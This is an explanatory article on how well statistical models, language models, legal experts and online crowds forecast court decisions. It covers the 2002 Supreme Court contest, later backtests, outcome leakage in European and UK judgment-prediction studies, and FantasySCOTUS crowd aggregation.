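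### How to win on votes and lose on outcomes

Much of the explanation is Justice O'Connor, who was near the ideological center of the Court. Jackson and Vignarajah found that she was in the majority in more than three quarters of the 5–4 decisions over ten terms. A forecaster who mispredicted her vote could therefore get the outcome of the case wrong.

An invented example with several cases shows the effect more clearly. The expert gets only O'Connor's vote wrong in the two close cases and every vote right in the two unanimous ones. The model predicts O'Connor's vote correctly in the close cases but wrongly puts two of the dissenters in the majority, and it predicts 5–4 reversals in both unanimous cases.

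| Actual decision | Expert's forecast | Expert's correct votes | Model's forecast | Model's correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 to reverse | 5–4 to affirm (wrong) | 8 | 7–2 to reverse (right) | 7 |
| 5–4 to affirm | 5–4 to reverse (wrong) | 8 | 7–2 to affirm (right) | 7 |
| 9–0 to reverse | 9–0 to reverse (right) | 9 | 5–4 to reverse (right) | 5 |
| 9–0 to affirm | 9–0 to affirm (right) | 9 | 5–4 to reverse (wrong) | 4 |
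| Total | 2 of 4 outcomes | 34 of 36 | 3 of 4 outcomes | 23 of 36 |

The expert predicts 11 more votes correctly than the model but one fewer case outcome. When the expert knows that a case will be unanimous, they get several extra votes right, but the outcome counts only once, whatever the margin.

In the contest, the experts predicted O'Connor's votes less accurately than any other justice's, and much less accurately than the model did. Their accuracy was highest for the justices at the ideological extremes and fell toward the center from both sides. We would expect this pattern if the experts relied on ideology, because ideology is least useful for predicting the justices in the middle. The model was significantly better than the experts on O'Connor, Justice Kennedy and Chief Justice Rehnquist, and Martin and colleagues think this explains much of its success.

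A simple tendency in O'Connor's record may have helped the model. When the other eight justices split into their usual blocs of four, O'Connor joined the conservatives 82 times and the liberals 28 times over the ten terms. A procedure that counts every past case equally will pick up such a tendency. Martin and colleagues point out that lawyers learn to concentrate on a few leading cases, which may be the ones in which a centrist justice did something unusual.

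### Where legal knowledge helped

The experts did significantly better than the model in cases about judicial power, which mostly concerned narrow points of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, a plaintiff had sued in state court under a statute that allowed suits in either state or federal court. The Court had to decide whether the statute's wording prevented the defendant from moving the case to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

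Martin and colleagues suggest that such cases depend on the text of a statute or on precedent, which only the experts could read. The outcome matters little outside the courts, so the justices have less ideological reason to disagree. The experts were also relatively good at predicting votes in federalism cases, which concern the division of power between the states and the national government. The model did particularly well in economic cases.

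These comparisons involve few cases: 16 on economic activity, 14 each on civil rights and criminal procedure, eight on judicial power and five on federalism. With eight cases, a single decision moves a score by 12.5 percentage points, and Martin and colleagues caution that the results are sensitive to how one sorts the cases. The team also found the pattern by looking at results for several areas. "Trust the lawyers on procedure" is therefore a plausible rule, but it would need testing on another term before anyone relied on it.

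Legal expertise did not help in every technical field. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, which concerned a law that had extended copyrights, both experts expected the Court to reverse, but the model correctly predicted that it would affirm. *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program*, a 2003 announcement about the project by Washington University in St. Louis, gives the case as an example of a clear split between the two methods.

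### Testing the 16-point gap

The 59.1 percent figure is the share of individual expert forecasts that were right. It is a fair estimate of accuracy for a client who consults one expert, but a client with three opinions would probably follow the majority. The team also scored the experts by majority vote. The majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21. In the other seven, there were only two experts, and they disagreed, so the experts' majority score depends on how one counts these ties.

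| Treatment of the seven ties | Experts' accuracy | p-value of the model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 58.8% | 0.067 |
| Assume a third expert would have broken them with the experts' usual accuracy | 64.7% | 0.262 |
| Leave them out | 65.6% | not given |

Neither p-value meets the usual threshold of 0.05, partly because the sample is smaller, with 68 majority forecasts instead of 171 individual ones. But counting each forecast separately had made the evidence look stronger than it was, because it treated experts on the same case as independent. A misleading case probably led more than one of them to the wrong forecast.

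The team's test also treats the model's forecasts and the experts' as separate samples, although both cover the same cases. A better test would use only the cases that one side got right and the other got wrong. If ties count as wrong, the model was right in 11 more cases than the experts. If the two sides split on 25 cases, the model was right in 18 and the experts in 7, and p is about 0.04. If they split on 35, the counts are 23 and 12, and p is about 0.09. The model was probably better than the panel that term, but one term isn't enough to be confident of that or of the size of the gap.

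Most of the experts were professors, which is another reason for caution. With a limit of three cases each, the 12 attorneys made at most 36 of the 171 forecasts. The two groups could easily have differed in accuracy without the average showing it. For instance, if the attorneys had made 25 forecasts and got 20 right, the academics' accuracy would have been about 55 percent. The experts' average is therefore weak evidence of how well lawyers who argue appeals for a living predict decisions.

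A programming error also complicates the model's record. Martin and colleagues disclose that a bug in the code that applied the trees to the new cases caused errors in some of the forecasts first posted on the website, which they later corrected. The 75 percent refers to the corrected forecasts, which are not exactly the ones the public could read beforehand. The correction left little room for hindsight, because the error was in applying the trees and not in the trees themselves.

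### Against a rule that always predicts reversal

The experts look worse, and the model less impressive, when compared with the simple rule of always predicting "reverse." Jackson and Vignarajah report that in the 2002 term the Court reversed 24.6 percent of the rulings it reviewed, vacated 42.1 percent and affirmed 33.3 percent. The contest counted vacated rulings as reversed, so by these figures the rule would have been right 66.7 percent of the time.

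Other counts are higher. Wermiel's *Supreme Court Reversals* cites a *National Law Journal* figure of 74 percent for the term, and the Outside the Beltway blog post *9TH CIRCUIT* gives 59 of 80 cases, nearly the same share. Wermiel explains that the *Journal* includes cases the Court decided without full briefing and argument. The contest did not cover those cases. None of these counts matches the contest's 68 cases exactly.

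At the two rates, the simple rule would have forecast between 45 and 50 of the 68 cases correctly. The model got 51 right, one to six more than the rule. The experts' accuracy was equivalent to about 40 correct forecasts. Between half and nine tenths of the gap between the experts and the model therefore exists because the experts did worse than the simple rule.

Forecasters in 2002 could have used the rule of always predicting reversal. Katz and colleagues report that, over the long run, 63 percent of case outcomes and 57 percent of justices' votes were reversals. They also say that few legal experts would use a coin toss as the baseline.

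The experts must have predicted "affirm" too often, or in the wrong cases. They may have neglected base rates, as Meehl thought clinicians did. They were better at forecasting individual justices' votes, with accuracy about 11 points above the long-run rate at which justices vote to reverse. They evidently knew a lot about the justices, but this did not make them good at predicting case outcomes.

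Both the model and the experts might have done better if they had been asked for probabilities. Without them, the model has a Brier score of 0.25 and the experts have 0.41. Both are worse than the 0.22 earned by giving every case a two-thirds chance of reversal in a term when two thirds of the decisions were reversals.

### What the critics said

In 2004 a political science journal published the results with comments from four outsiders. Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, objected to the model's forecast in *Lawrence v. Texas*, a challenge to a state law that made gay sex a crime. The model predicted the Court would uphold the law 5–4. Two of the three experts correctly predicted it would strike the law down 6–3. In *Press Room Predictions*, Greenhouse (2004) calls the forecast "such a gaffe" that it raised doubts about whether the modeling was worth the effort.

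*Lawrence v. Texas* resembles Meehl's broken-leg example. The Court had agreed to reconsider *Bowers v. Hardwick*, its 1986 decision that states could punish gay sex, as the *Times* reported in December 2002. Anyone who followed the Court could see that some justices might be ready to abandon the precedent. The model had only the six coded facts, such as a conservative ruling from a Texas court. But one conspicuous miss is weak evidence of a method's overall accuracy, and the experts also missed cases, including *Eldred*. A mistake in a famous case attracts more attention than one in a copyright or pension dispute, although both count the same in the score.

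Greenhouse's own forecasts were about as accurate as the model's. Epstein, who introduced the comments, reports that Greenhouse made predictions in 16 cases while covering that term. Twelve were correct, two were wrong and two were partly right, for a score of 75 percent. Greenhouse had advantages over both the model and the panel, though, so this is limited evidence that a good journalist can match the model. One advantage was hearing the oral arguments first and relying on them heavily. In *Lawrence*, for example, the *Times* ran Greenhouse's report on the argument under the headline "Court Appears Ready to Reverse a Sodomy Law."

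Greenhouse's other advantage was that she could choose which cases to forecast. She wrote 27 reports on the Court but forecast only 16 cases, whereas the model had to forecast every one. A reporter can skip a case when the justices' questions point in both directions. A fair comparison would need the model's score on the same 16 cases, and even then the sample would be small, since a score of 75 percent on 16 cases has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Her record suggests that oral argument can be useful to someone who knows how to interpret it. The contest could not test this because both sides had to forecast before the argument.

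Many readers took the contest as a test of whether law or politics drives the Court's decisions, and the model's win seemed to support politics. The law professor Suzanna Sherry argued that law still mattered, and pointed to the procedural cases, in which the experts predicted every justice's votes better than the model did. Epstein agreed that an account of the Court needs both law and politics.

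Martin and colleagues say they did not set out to test legal against political explanations of the justices' decisions, and their design was poorly suited to doing so. The experts considered the justices' ideology as well as the law, so their wrong predictions are not all evidence against legal explanations. The model did not use precedent, but some of its inputs, such as the area of law or the type of party, may have indirectly reflected legal differences. The contest compared two ways of using information, but the experts and the model also had different information.

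Caldeira, in *Expert Judgment versus Statistical Models*, praised the project and urged the team to continue and expand it. According to Epstein's summary, he cited research in which people predict worse than almost any regression equation, and would have been astonished if the experts had won. He also suspected that the experts' knowledge had hurt them. He thought specialists' jurisprudential and ideological commitments lead them to discount conflicting information, so novices might have made fewer errors. The team recruited no novices, so the contest did not test this. Online prediction games later brought in many amateurs.

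The subtitle of Caldeira's comment, "Explanation versus Prediction," points to a tension in the project. Martin and colleagues hold that the best test of an explanatory theory is whether it can predict future events. Their model predicted future decisions with hardly any theory, and they warned against reading its trees as causal explanations. A forecast may be enough for a client deciding whether to settle, but a lawyer planning an appeal needs to know which arguments could change a justice's mind, and a tree that forecasts reversal because the lower court's ruling was liberal doesn't show that.

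Nobody repeated the contest with a new panel the next year. Washington University in St. Louis attributed this mainly to the cost and complexity of finding experts and collecting their predictions, though the team planned to keep publishing the model's forecasts. The model had a separate tree for each of the nine justices, and two of these became obsolete when Rehnquist died in September 2005 and O'Connor retired in January 2006. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) criticizes the 2002 model for this lack of generality. The model in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) was built to work with any set of justices, and it predicted 70.2 percent of outcomes correctly over nearly two centuries of cases.

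## Tests of models on cases already decided

The 2002 contest covered only 68 cases, whereas a backtest can cover thousands. But a good backtest score means little unless the researchers kept traces of the known outcomes out of the model's data.

### A model that follows the Court through time

In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman built a general model from the Supreme Court Database, in which specialists have coded up to 240 facts about each decision. They started with facts such as the parties, the lower court, the legal issue and the reason the Court took the case. They then calculated others from each justice's record, including how often the justice had dissented or voted to reverse, and how far the justice's usual political leaning was from that of the ruling below.

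The model is a random forest, a large collection of classification trees like those of 2002. Each tree learns from a random sample of the past votes and a random selection of the facts. The forest averages the trees' forecasts, which tends to cancel out the quirks that individual trees pick up from their samples. The justice's identity is only one of the facts about each vote, so the forest can keep making forecasts when a justice leaves.

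Katz's team tested the forest one term at a time. To forecast the 1950 term, for example, they trained it only on decisions from earlier terms. They then added the 1950 decisions to the training data and forecast 1951. They added five trees each term and started a new forest when the Court's membership changed. In one respect the test was slightly harder than real forecasting, because the team did not update the forest within a term, so a December ruling could not inform a January forecast.

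One of the forest's inputs, the time between oral argument and decision, is not fully known until the Court decides. The model uses it because quick decisions are often unanimous. Katz's team argue that this is not leakage, since a forecaster can count the days as they pass and run the model again. But on day 60 a forecaster knows only that the case has taken at least 60 days, while the historical records give the full delay. The backtest therefore most resembles a forecast made on the eve of the decision, and a forecast made before argument should score lower.

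### How far the model beat simple rules

Always predicting reversal would have done badly over two centuries, because the Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history. The rule is hard to beat today because the reversal rate was 63 percent, but only over the last 35 terms in the data. Katz's team therefore used a more flexible baseline, which predicts whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms. They picked ten because it was close to the best choice in hindsight, an advantage no real forecaster would have had.

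| Method, 1816 to 2015 | Outcomes predicted correctly | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| More common result of the previous ten terms | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| Always "not reversed" | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| Always "reversed" | 40.4% | 37.9% |

The last two rows are calculated from the team's counts of cases and votes. The forest beat the ten-term rule by 2.7 percentage points on case outcomes, or between one and two cases in a term of 60. It beat the rule by 5.7 points on votes, but the team's breakdown of correct votes implies that the forest's accuracy was nearer 70 percent, which would reduce the lead to about four points. With 28,000 cases, even a small lead is unlikely to be luck. When the team compared the two methods' case-level accuracy term by term, the less favorable of two tests gave a p-value of 0.03.

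In the early decades the ten-term rule was often better than the forest, partly because the forest had few past cases to learn from. The forest moved ahead after the Civil War and was consistently better from the time of Chief Justice Fuller, who took office in 1888. Over the last century of the data, it beat the ten-term rule by nearly 5 percent. But under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, its performance dipped relative to both the ten-term rule and the rule of always predicting reversal. Katz's team could not tell whether the Court had changed permanently, but they thought it had become less predictable.

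For someone with a pending case, the Roberts years are more relevant than the average since 1816, and in those years the forest's advantage over a simple rule was smaller than it had been for a century. The backtest is good evidence that a model can beat simple rules over a long period, but it included no human forecasters, so it provides no evidence about whether this model would have beaten a lawyer.

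### Oral argument, and the problem with random splits

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, used evidence that neither side in the 2002 contest had. They turned transcripts of oral arguments from 2005 to 2015 into 55 variables about what the justices said, and combined these with coded facts about each case. Their method, boosting, builds decision trees one after another and gives more weight each time to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

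| Information used | Outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Coded case facts | 60.6% |
| Oral argument | 72.5% |
| Both | 74.04% |
| None (always predict that the petitioner wins) | 67.98% |

With the coded facts alone, the model did seven points worse than the simple rule. Nearly all of its value came from the oral argument, which fits Linda Greenhouse's success as a forecaster who attended the hearings. The full model beat the rule by 6.06 points, or about five cases in a term of 80, though Kaufman and colleagues put it at seven.

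Tenfold cross-validation may have inflated these scores. In this method, a researcher divides the cases at random into ten groups, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until every group has been tested. The model never trains on the case it has to predict, but it can train on decisions from 2014 and then "predict" one from 2008. Suppose the Court began to reverse a particular appeals court more often in 2010. A model trained only on earlier decisions would miss some of the first reversals, because its training data would not reflect the change. With a random split, the model would already have learned from later reversals.

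Kaufman and colleagues' figures do not show how much the random split helped. When they retested an earlier model, CourtCast, using cross-validation, it scored higher than the 70 percent accuracy its creator had reported from a single division into training and test cases. But they also gave it more years of data and more accurate data, so the change of test may not explain the higher score.

Kaufman and colleagues' comparison of their model with Katz's forest is also misleading. They say that their model's lead over the baseline is almost three times the forest's, but they calculated the forest's lead by subtracting a baseline for cases since 2000 from an accuracy score for cases since 1816. The forest's lead over a baseline for its own cases was somewhat larger. The two models were also tested on different cases and in different ways.

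Even coded records can contain information that was not available before the ruling. The inputs to {Marshall}+, an earlier model from Katz's team, included the month of the ruling, which nobody knows until the Court rules. Kaufman and colleagues found that the model was much less accurate than reported when they left out such variables, and they came close to the reported figure when they put them back.

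A less obvious risk is that specialists code some facts, such as the area of law, after reading the decision. Kaufman and colleagues see no way the timing would change the coding. This seems right for a party's identity, but a case can raise several issues, and a coder who has read the opinion knows which one the Court treated as decisive.

Both models are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since turned to language models to forecast recent terms.

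### Models that read a court's own judgments

Most courts have no equivalent of the Supreme Court Database, so researchers used the text of published judgments instead. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) studied 584 judgments on three rights: freedom from torture and degrading treatment, the right to a fair trial, and respect for private and family life. For each right, they chose equal numbers of cases in which the court had and had not found a violation. They counted the most frequent words and short phrases in each judgment and trained a model to weight each one for or against a violation. On average, the model was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

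Aletras and colleagues had no access to the applications and briefs that the judges read before deciding, so they used the court's published judgments instead, removing the final section of each, which announces the result. They disclosed this substitution and acknowledged that the court might describe the facts in a way that suits the outcome.

They gave three reasons to think the problem was limited. The court usually takes its account of the facts from national courts, it has to appear neutral, and the parties seldom dispute the facts. These are reasonable grounds for believing the facts are true, but a true account can still be selective. A judge who has concluded that the police treated a prisoner lawfully has reason to describe the medical checks in detail, while one who has concluded the opposite may write more about the injuries. The parties could accept both accounts, and a model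 that counts words could distinguish them.

This affects the study's main conclusion about judges as well as its accuracy figure. The section on the facts predicted outcomes best. Aletras and colleagues took this as support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case rather than to legal rules. But the same result would appear if judges responded to legal rules and then wrote up the facts to fit their decisions.

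The sample also differed greatly from the cases a lawyer sees. In 2015 the court issued 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, most of which it does not publish. The model could learn only from the roughly 1 percent that reached a judgment on the merits. A lawyer advising a client who is thinking of applying would first need to predict whether the court will consider the case at all.

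### Documents from before the judgment

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues proposed separate names for two tasks that researchers had been calling prediction. They call the task forecasting when a model uses documents from before the decision, and classification when it uses text written afterwards, even if the case is new to the model. They also reported that the 2016 data still contained some of the court's own arguments that referred to the outcome. An earlier model by Medvedeva's team corrected this and averaged 75 percent accuracy across nine rights, but it still used published judgments. Its accuracy fell when the team trained it on older cases and tested it on newer ones.

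The two tasks could be tested directly because the European court publishes a short document when it wants a government to respond to an application. The document contains the applicant's account of the facts and some questions for the government. The court does this for about 15 to 20 percent of applications, often years before the judgment. In a 2014 document about a Hungarian prison, for example, the court asked whether cramped conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment.

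Medvedeva and colleagues took cases that had both a document of this kind and a final decision. They trained one set of models on the early documents and another on the facts as described in the final judgments of the same cases. The models trained on the early documents did worse, and the team concluded that forecasting is much harder than classifying. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes an online system that uses the early documents to predict decisions and is designed to display its predictions beside the court's actual decisions. The system was right about 70 percent of the time.

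The drop may not all be due to leakage. The early document gives only the applicant's side, while the facts in the judgment also include the government's, which could legitimately help a model predict the outcome. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need both the application and the government's reply from before the judgment. A lawyer at the early stage has neither the leaked information nor the government's side, so the lower score is the relevant one.

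The two tasks were widely confused. In her doctoral thesis, Medvedeva reviewed the systems then available and found that most could not forecast future decisions, according to COHUBICOL's *Medvedeva defends her PhD on Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decision* (2022).

### Employment claims and the phrases that give them away

Researchers often have no early documents to use instead. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure leakage when only the judgments are available. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal and discrimination. One judgment often decides several claims, and the worker may win some and lose others.

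A language model wrote a short summary of the facts of each case, and another extracted a description of each claim, such as "discrimination due to age". The prediction models received only these two texts and had to predict whether the worker would win, lose, or get some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence. They were trained on 32,030 claims that a language model had labeled from the judgments. They were tested on the remaining 1,128, for which a human expert had read the full judgment and recorded the outcome.

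The study scores forecasters by Macro-F1, which prevents a model from doing well by always choosing the most common result. For each of the three outcomes, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall is the share of the actual instances that it found. These combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Workers lost 48.8 percent of the claims, so always predicting a loss would be right almost half the time. But that strategy would have an F1 of 66 for losses and zero for the other two outcomes, for a Macro-F1 of about 22.

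Two law PhD students who specialized in employment law predicted outcomes from the same summaries and claim descriptions. The best model in the table below used 5,000 three-word sequences. Watson and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek, to pick out any that might reveal the result, and it chose 200, or 4 percent. These included phrases like "claimant failed to", which a tribunal would write only after weighing the evidence. The researchers then trained a model on the 200 phrases alone, tested the original model on texts with the phrases removed, and trained a new model with the phrases removed from the start.

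| Forecaster | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.27 |
| New model trained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Original model, phrases removed from the test texts | 60.85 |
| Model trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.07 |
| DeepSeek, after five solved examples | 54 |
| Law PhD students | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, with no examples | 47 |

The model that used only the 200 phrases scored about five points higher than the students. It used nothing else from the facts, so its higher score is not evidence of legal skill. If Watson and colleagues had published only the first score and the students' score, the study would have looked like another case of a model outperforming experts.

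Yet removing the phrases before training lowered performance by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that models take shortcuts when they can, but can still find useful information when the shortcuts are gone. That may be right, but a summary written with hindsight may also reveal the outcome in many small ways, so a model trained without those 200 phrases could still rely on clues that nobody listed.

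The list is a weak point. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on whether a phrase leaked in 73 percent of cases. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67 percent and with the professor on only 53 percent, little better than chance. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which made the model more likely to predict a win, but a worker whose employer has withheld wages could describe the claim in those words on the first day. So some of the 56 points may come from legitimate information, and some real leaks probably stayed in the model that was supposed to have none.

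In another check, which does not depend on the list, at least one of two annotators thought that the text gave away the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. Almost all of the standard models scored higher on these claims than on the rest. The exception was a model that used only single words, so it could not detect phrases like "was unfairly dismissed".

The comparison with the students also has limits. The fact summaries were short paragraphs averaging about 80 tokens, which gave the students little chance to use legal skill. The model had learned from 32,030 past claims how often each type succeeds, and the students had no such record. Their low score may reflect poor knowledge of base rates more than poor legal judgment. Two students reading summaries are also a poor substitute for an employment lawyer who has the file and has met the client.

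### When a text search finds the answer

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested for leakage with a simple program that did no legal reasoning. The study used decisions from public court registries in France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Most of its tasks asked a language model to label a document, for example by the type of court that issued it. For comparison, the program searched the document's first 1,500 characters for the name of one of the possible labels. If it found none, it guessed the most common label.

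The documents in the Dutch and French tasks had the answers printed near the top. On the Dutch task, which had two labels, the search was right 96 percent of the time, against 50 percent for always guessing the more common label. On the French task, it was right 84 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing.

Ovcharov then replaced the label names with a blank marker and gave nine language models the same documents again. Eight of them lost a significant amount of accuracy on most of the six tasks where the search had found answers. On the Dutch task, one model's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 52.3 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5's barely changed. The gap between the best and worst models on that task grew from less than one point to 48 points, so leakage had hidden almost all of the difference between them.

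Only one of Ovcharov's tasks asked for the outcome of a case. The models read the facts section of French decisions, without the ruling, and chose among seven outcomes. The text search found no leaked answers. Seven of the nine models scored between 30 and 41 percent, and the best scored 44.2 percent. Always guessing the most common outcome would have scored 32 percent. Most of the decisions came from France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, which reviews points of law, so the facts alone may be of little help in predicting who will win. Still, these scores are far below the near-perfect ones on the leaking tasks.

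Mistakes in scoring can also make models look worse than they are. In an earlier release, Ovcharov's program marked answers wrong if they contained Czech accent marks, which understated some models' accuracy on one task by up to 90 points.

### The same dispute, early and late

In *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, Manathunga and Doan (2026) compared texts from two stages of a dispute, using decisions of the North Carolina Industrial Commission, which rules on disputed claims for workplace injuries. Each decision normally has an "Issues" section, which lists the questions for the hearing, and a "Findings of Fact" section, which sets out the evidence. Without training on past cases, eight language models predicted whether the worker had won. Manathunga and Doan also trained several older kinds of text model.

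| Method | Accuracy from the issues | Accuracy from the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, average | 51% | 84% |
| Trained text models, average | 66% | 70% |
| Always predict that the worker wins | 63% | 65% |

When given the list of issues, every language model did worse than a rule that always predicts the worker will win. The models correctly identified about 72 percent of the workers who lost, but only about 39 percent of those who won. Like the experts of 2002, they gave too little weight to how often the more common outcome occurs. The trained models had learned that frequency from past cases and did slightly better than the rule.

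The language models did far better than everything else when they were given the findings. The underlying events precede the hearing, but the commission writes the findings after it has heard the witnesses and decided whom to believe. If it finds that a doctor's evidence linked the injury to the job, it has settled much of the dispute. Manathunga and Doan treat the findings as facts that a party could gather before the hearing, though they note that someone who reads them may sense what the decision will be. An insurer that used the 84 percent figure to decide whether to deny a new claim would be relying on information it does not yet have.

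The gap between the two columns is only a rough measure of leakage, because the findings are longer and contain more legitimate detail, and because the two sets of cases are different (6,103 lists of issues and 14,225 sets of findings). The language models were also old or small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, so their poor results with early texts are little evidence of what current models could do.

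Later information can also improve a forecast without revealing the answer. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study in which Branting's team used models to predict whether the bar association would investigate complaints against American lawyers. Models given the text of the complaint had an F1 score of 0.52 out of 1. Adding other details from the complaint form and the lawyer's history raised it only to 0.55, but codes that staff assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. A forecaster who can wait for the codes should use them, but the 0.70 score would mislead someone who has to decide before staff assign them.

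### Checks to make before accepting that a model beats experts

These studies suggest six things to look for in any report that a model has outpredicted people.

- Find out when someone wrote or coded each input. Anything from after the decision may reveal the outcome, including a summary of the facts.
- Check that the model trained only on cases older than those it had to predict. A random split does not ensure this.
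- Compare the score with the best simple rule for the same cases and years. If the sample has equal numbers of each outcome, ask what the real proportions are.
- Look at who the experts were, how many took part and what they had to work with. They may have had less information than they would in practice, or no record of past outcomes.
- See whether the researchers removed phrases that give the answer away and tested again, and how well a plain search for those phrases does.
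- Give more weight to forecasts that someone recorded before the decision.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used French child custody rulings to predict whether children of separated parents would live with their mother, their father or both, and reports F1 scores as high as 92.85 percent. The inputs were facts that a language model had extracted from the rulings, so the study fails the first check. The courts chose the mother in 67.3 percent of the rulings, which makes a high score easier to reach. The 92.85 percent also comes from the best of many models, each trained on one judge's decisions, whereas a single model for all judges scored 82.63 percent. Zambrano wanted to find out whether it matters which judge decides a case, and compared the models only with one another. The results might give a family lawyer good reason to look up the judge's past rulings, but they give no reason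 to think that the model would forecast a pending case better than the lawyer.

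## Crowds and prediction markets on Supreme Court cases

Since 2009, thousands of people have forecast the Court's decisions on FantasySCOTUS, an online contest that the law professor Josh Blackman founded. They enter forecasts before a case is decided, so the contest avoids the main weakness of tests that use text from finished judgments. A crowd can forecast better than most of its members, but its advantage is smaller when they make the same mistakes.

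### Why pooling helps, and what limits it

Suppose three lawyers each forecast 60 percent of cases correctly, and one lawyer's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. All three are right in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. The majority is therefore right in 64.8 percent. For any odd number n of independent forecasters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

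Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k forecasters who are right. With 101 forecasters the result is 98 percent.

Real forecasters read the same briefs and hear the same argument, so a case that misleads one will probably mislead others. Suppose that in 70 percent of cases each forecaster has a 75 percent chance of being right, and that in the other 30 percent, which are misleading, the chance is only 25 percent. Each forecaster still averages 60 percent, but the majority does much worse than before.

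| Number of forecasters | Majority accuracy, independent mistakes | Majority accuracy, some misleading cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

A large crowd of this second kind gets nearly every ordinary case right and nearly every misleading case wrong, so adding people cannot raise its accuracy above 70 percent. The correlation between any two members' results is only about 0.22, but even that little shared error removes most of the benefit of adding people. The experts of 2002 were right 59 percent of the time individually and 66 percent at best when pooled.

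Averaging probabilities has a more dependable benefit. Suppose three people put the chance of reversal at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the Court reverses. Counting reversal as 1, their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their average forecast, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. The improvement of 0.06 equals the variance of the three forecasts, and it would be the same if the Court had affirmed. The average forecast's squared error is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error, but averaging gives no improvement when everyone makes the same forecast.

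### 277,201 ways to build a crowd

The 2017 study of FantasySCOTUS by Katz and colleagues covers the 2011 to 2016 terms, with 7,284 participants, 425 cases and 636,859 predicted votes. Anyone could join for free. The average participant played in 1.09 terms, and only six people played in all six terms. Participants typically predicted between six and twelve cases in each term they played.

The simplest way to combine the players' forecasts is to count each one equally and follow the majority. This was right in 66.4 percent of cases, against 64.6 percent for always predicting reversal, a difference of about eight cases in six years. The players must have shared many of their mistakes, because a majority vote among hundreds of players a term should otherwise have done far better.

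Katz and colleagues then tried relying on selected players. One method followed the player with the best record so far, or several players if they tied. It scored 65.7 percent when anyone with a record could be followed, and 72.8 percent when only players who had predicted at least five cases could be. The five-case minimum makes it harder to qualify by luck, since someone tossing a coin has a one in two chance of a perfect record after one case but only a one in 32 chance after five.

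Katz and colleagues also tested larger crowds, with up to 99 of the top-ranked players. They varied the size of the crowd and how many cases a player must have predicted to be included. They also tried excluding players whose past accuracy was below 62 or 70 percent, and giving more weight to those with better records or more experience. Including the simple majority, they scored 277,201 crowds on the same decisions.

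The often-quoted figure of 80.8 percent is the score of the best of these crowds, the 22 top-ranked players among those who had predicted at least five cases. The top player's prediction had about eight times the weight of the 22nd player's. The players' records came from earlier cases, but this method of forming the crowd was chosen using the results of all 425 cases, so nobody could have known in 2011 that it would score highest. Katz and colleagues describe the score as a ceiling.

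The average crowd beat the rule of always predicting reversal by 9.5 percentage points, which puts its accuracy at about 74 percent. This is the better estimate of what someone could have achieved by choosing sensibly in advance. Katz and colleagues note that an obvious starting point, ten players with at least ten cases each, already falls in the range where crowds did well. Only eight of the 277,201 crowds did worse than the simple rule, and all eight relied on two players who could not break a tie. The crowds drew on the same players and cases, so this consistency is less impressive than it sounds. It shows that the result does not depend on one lucky setting, but all the evidence comes from the same six terms.

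A cleaner test of the method that scored 80.8 percent would be to choose it using only the first three terms and score it on the last three. Its lead of about 28 cases over the average crowd would probably shrink.

### What late forecasts can include

The study counted only each player's last forecast, and some of the highest-scoring players changed their forecasts often. The selected crowds may therefore have done well partly because some members kept following a case, and not only because some were better at judging it. The study's cutoff was midnight on the day of the decision, and the Court usually announces its rulings at about ten in the morning. However, FantasySCOTUS's rules don't allow players to predict after the Court releases the decision.

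By June, an attentive player knows much more than the 2002 experts did. The justices usually write about the same number of opinions from each two-week sitting, so a player can guess who is writing the remaining ones from who has already written. Occasionally, much stronger evidence appears. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/9/22* (2022), markets put the chance that the Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade* at about 70 percent before a draft opinion leaked and close to 95 percent immediately afterwards. A contest that scores only final forecasts gives full credit to a player who waited for the leak.

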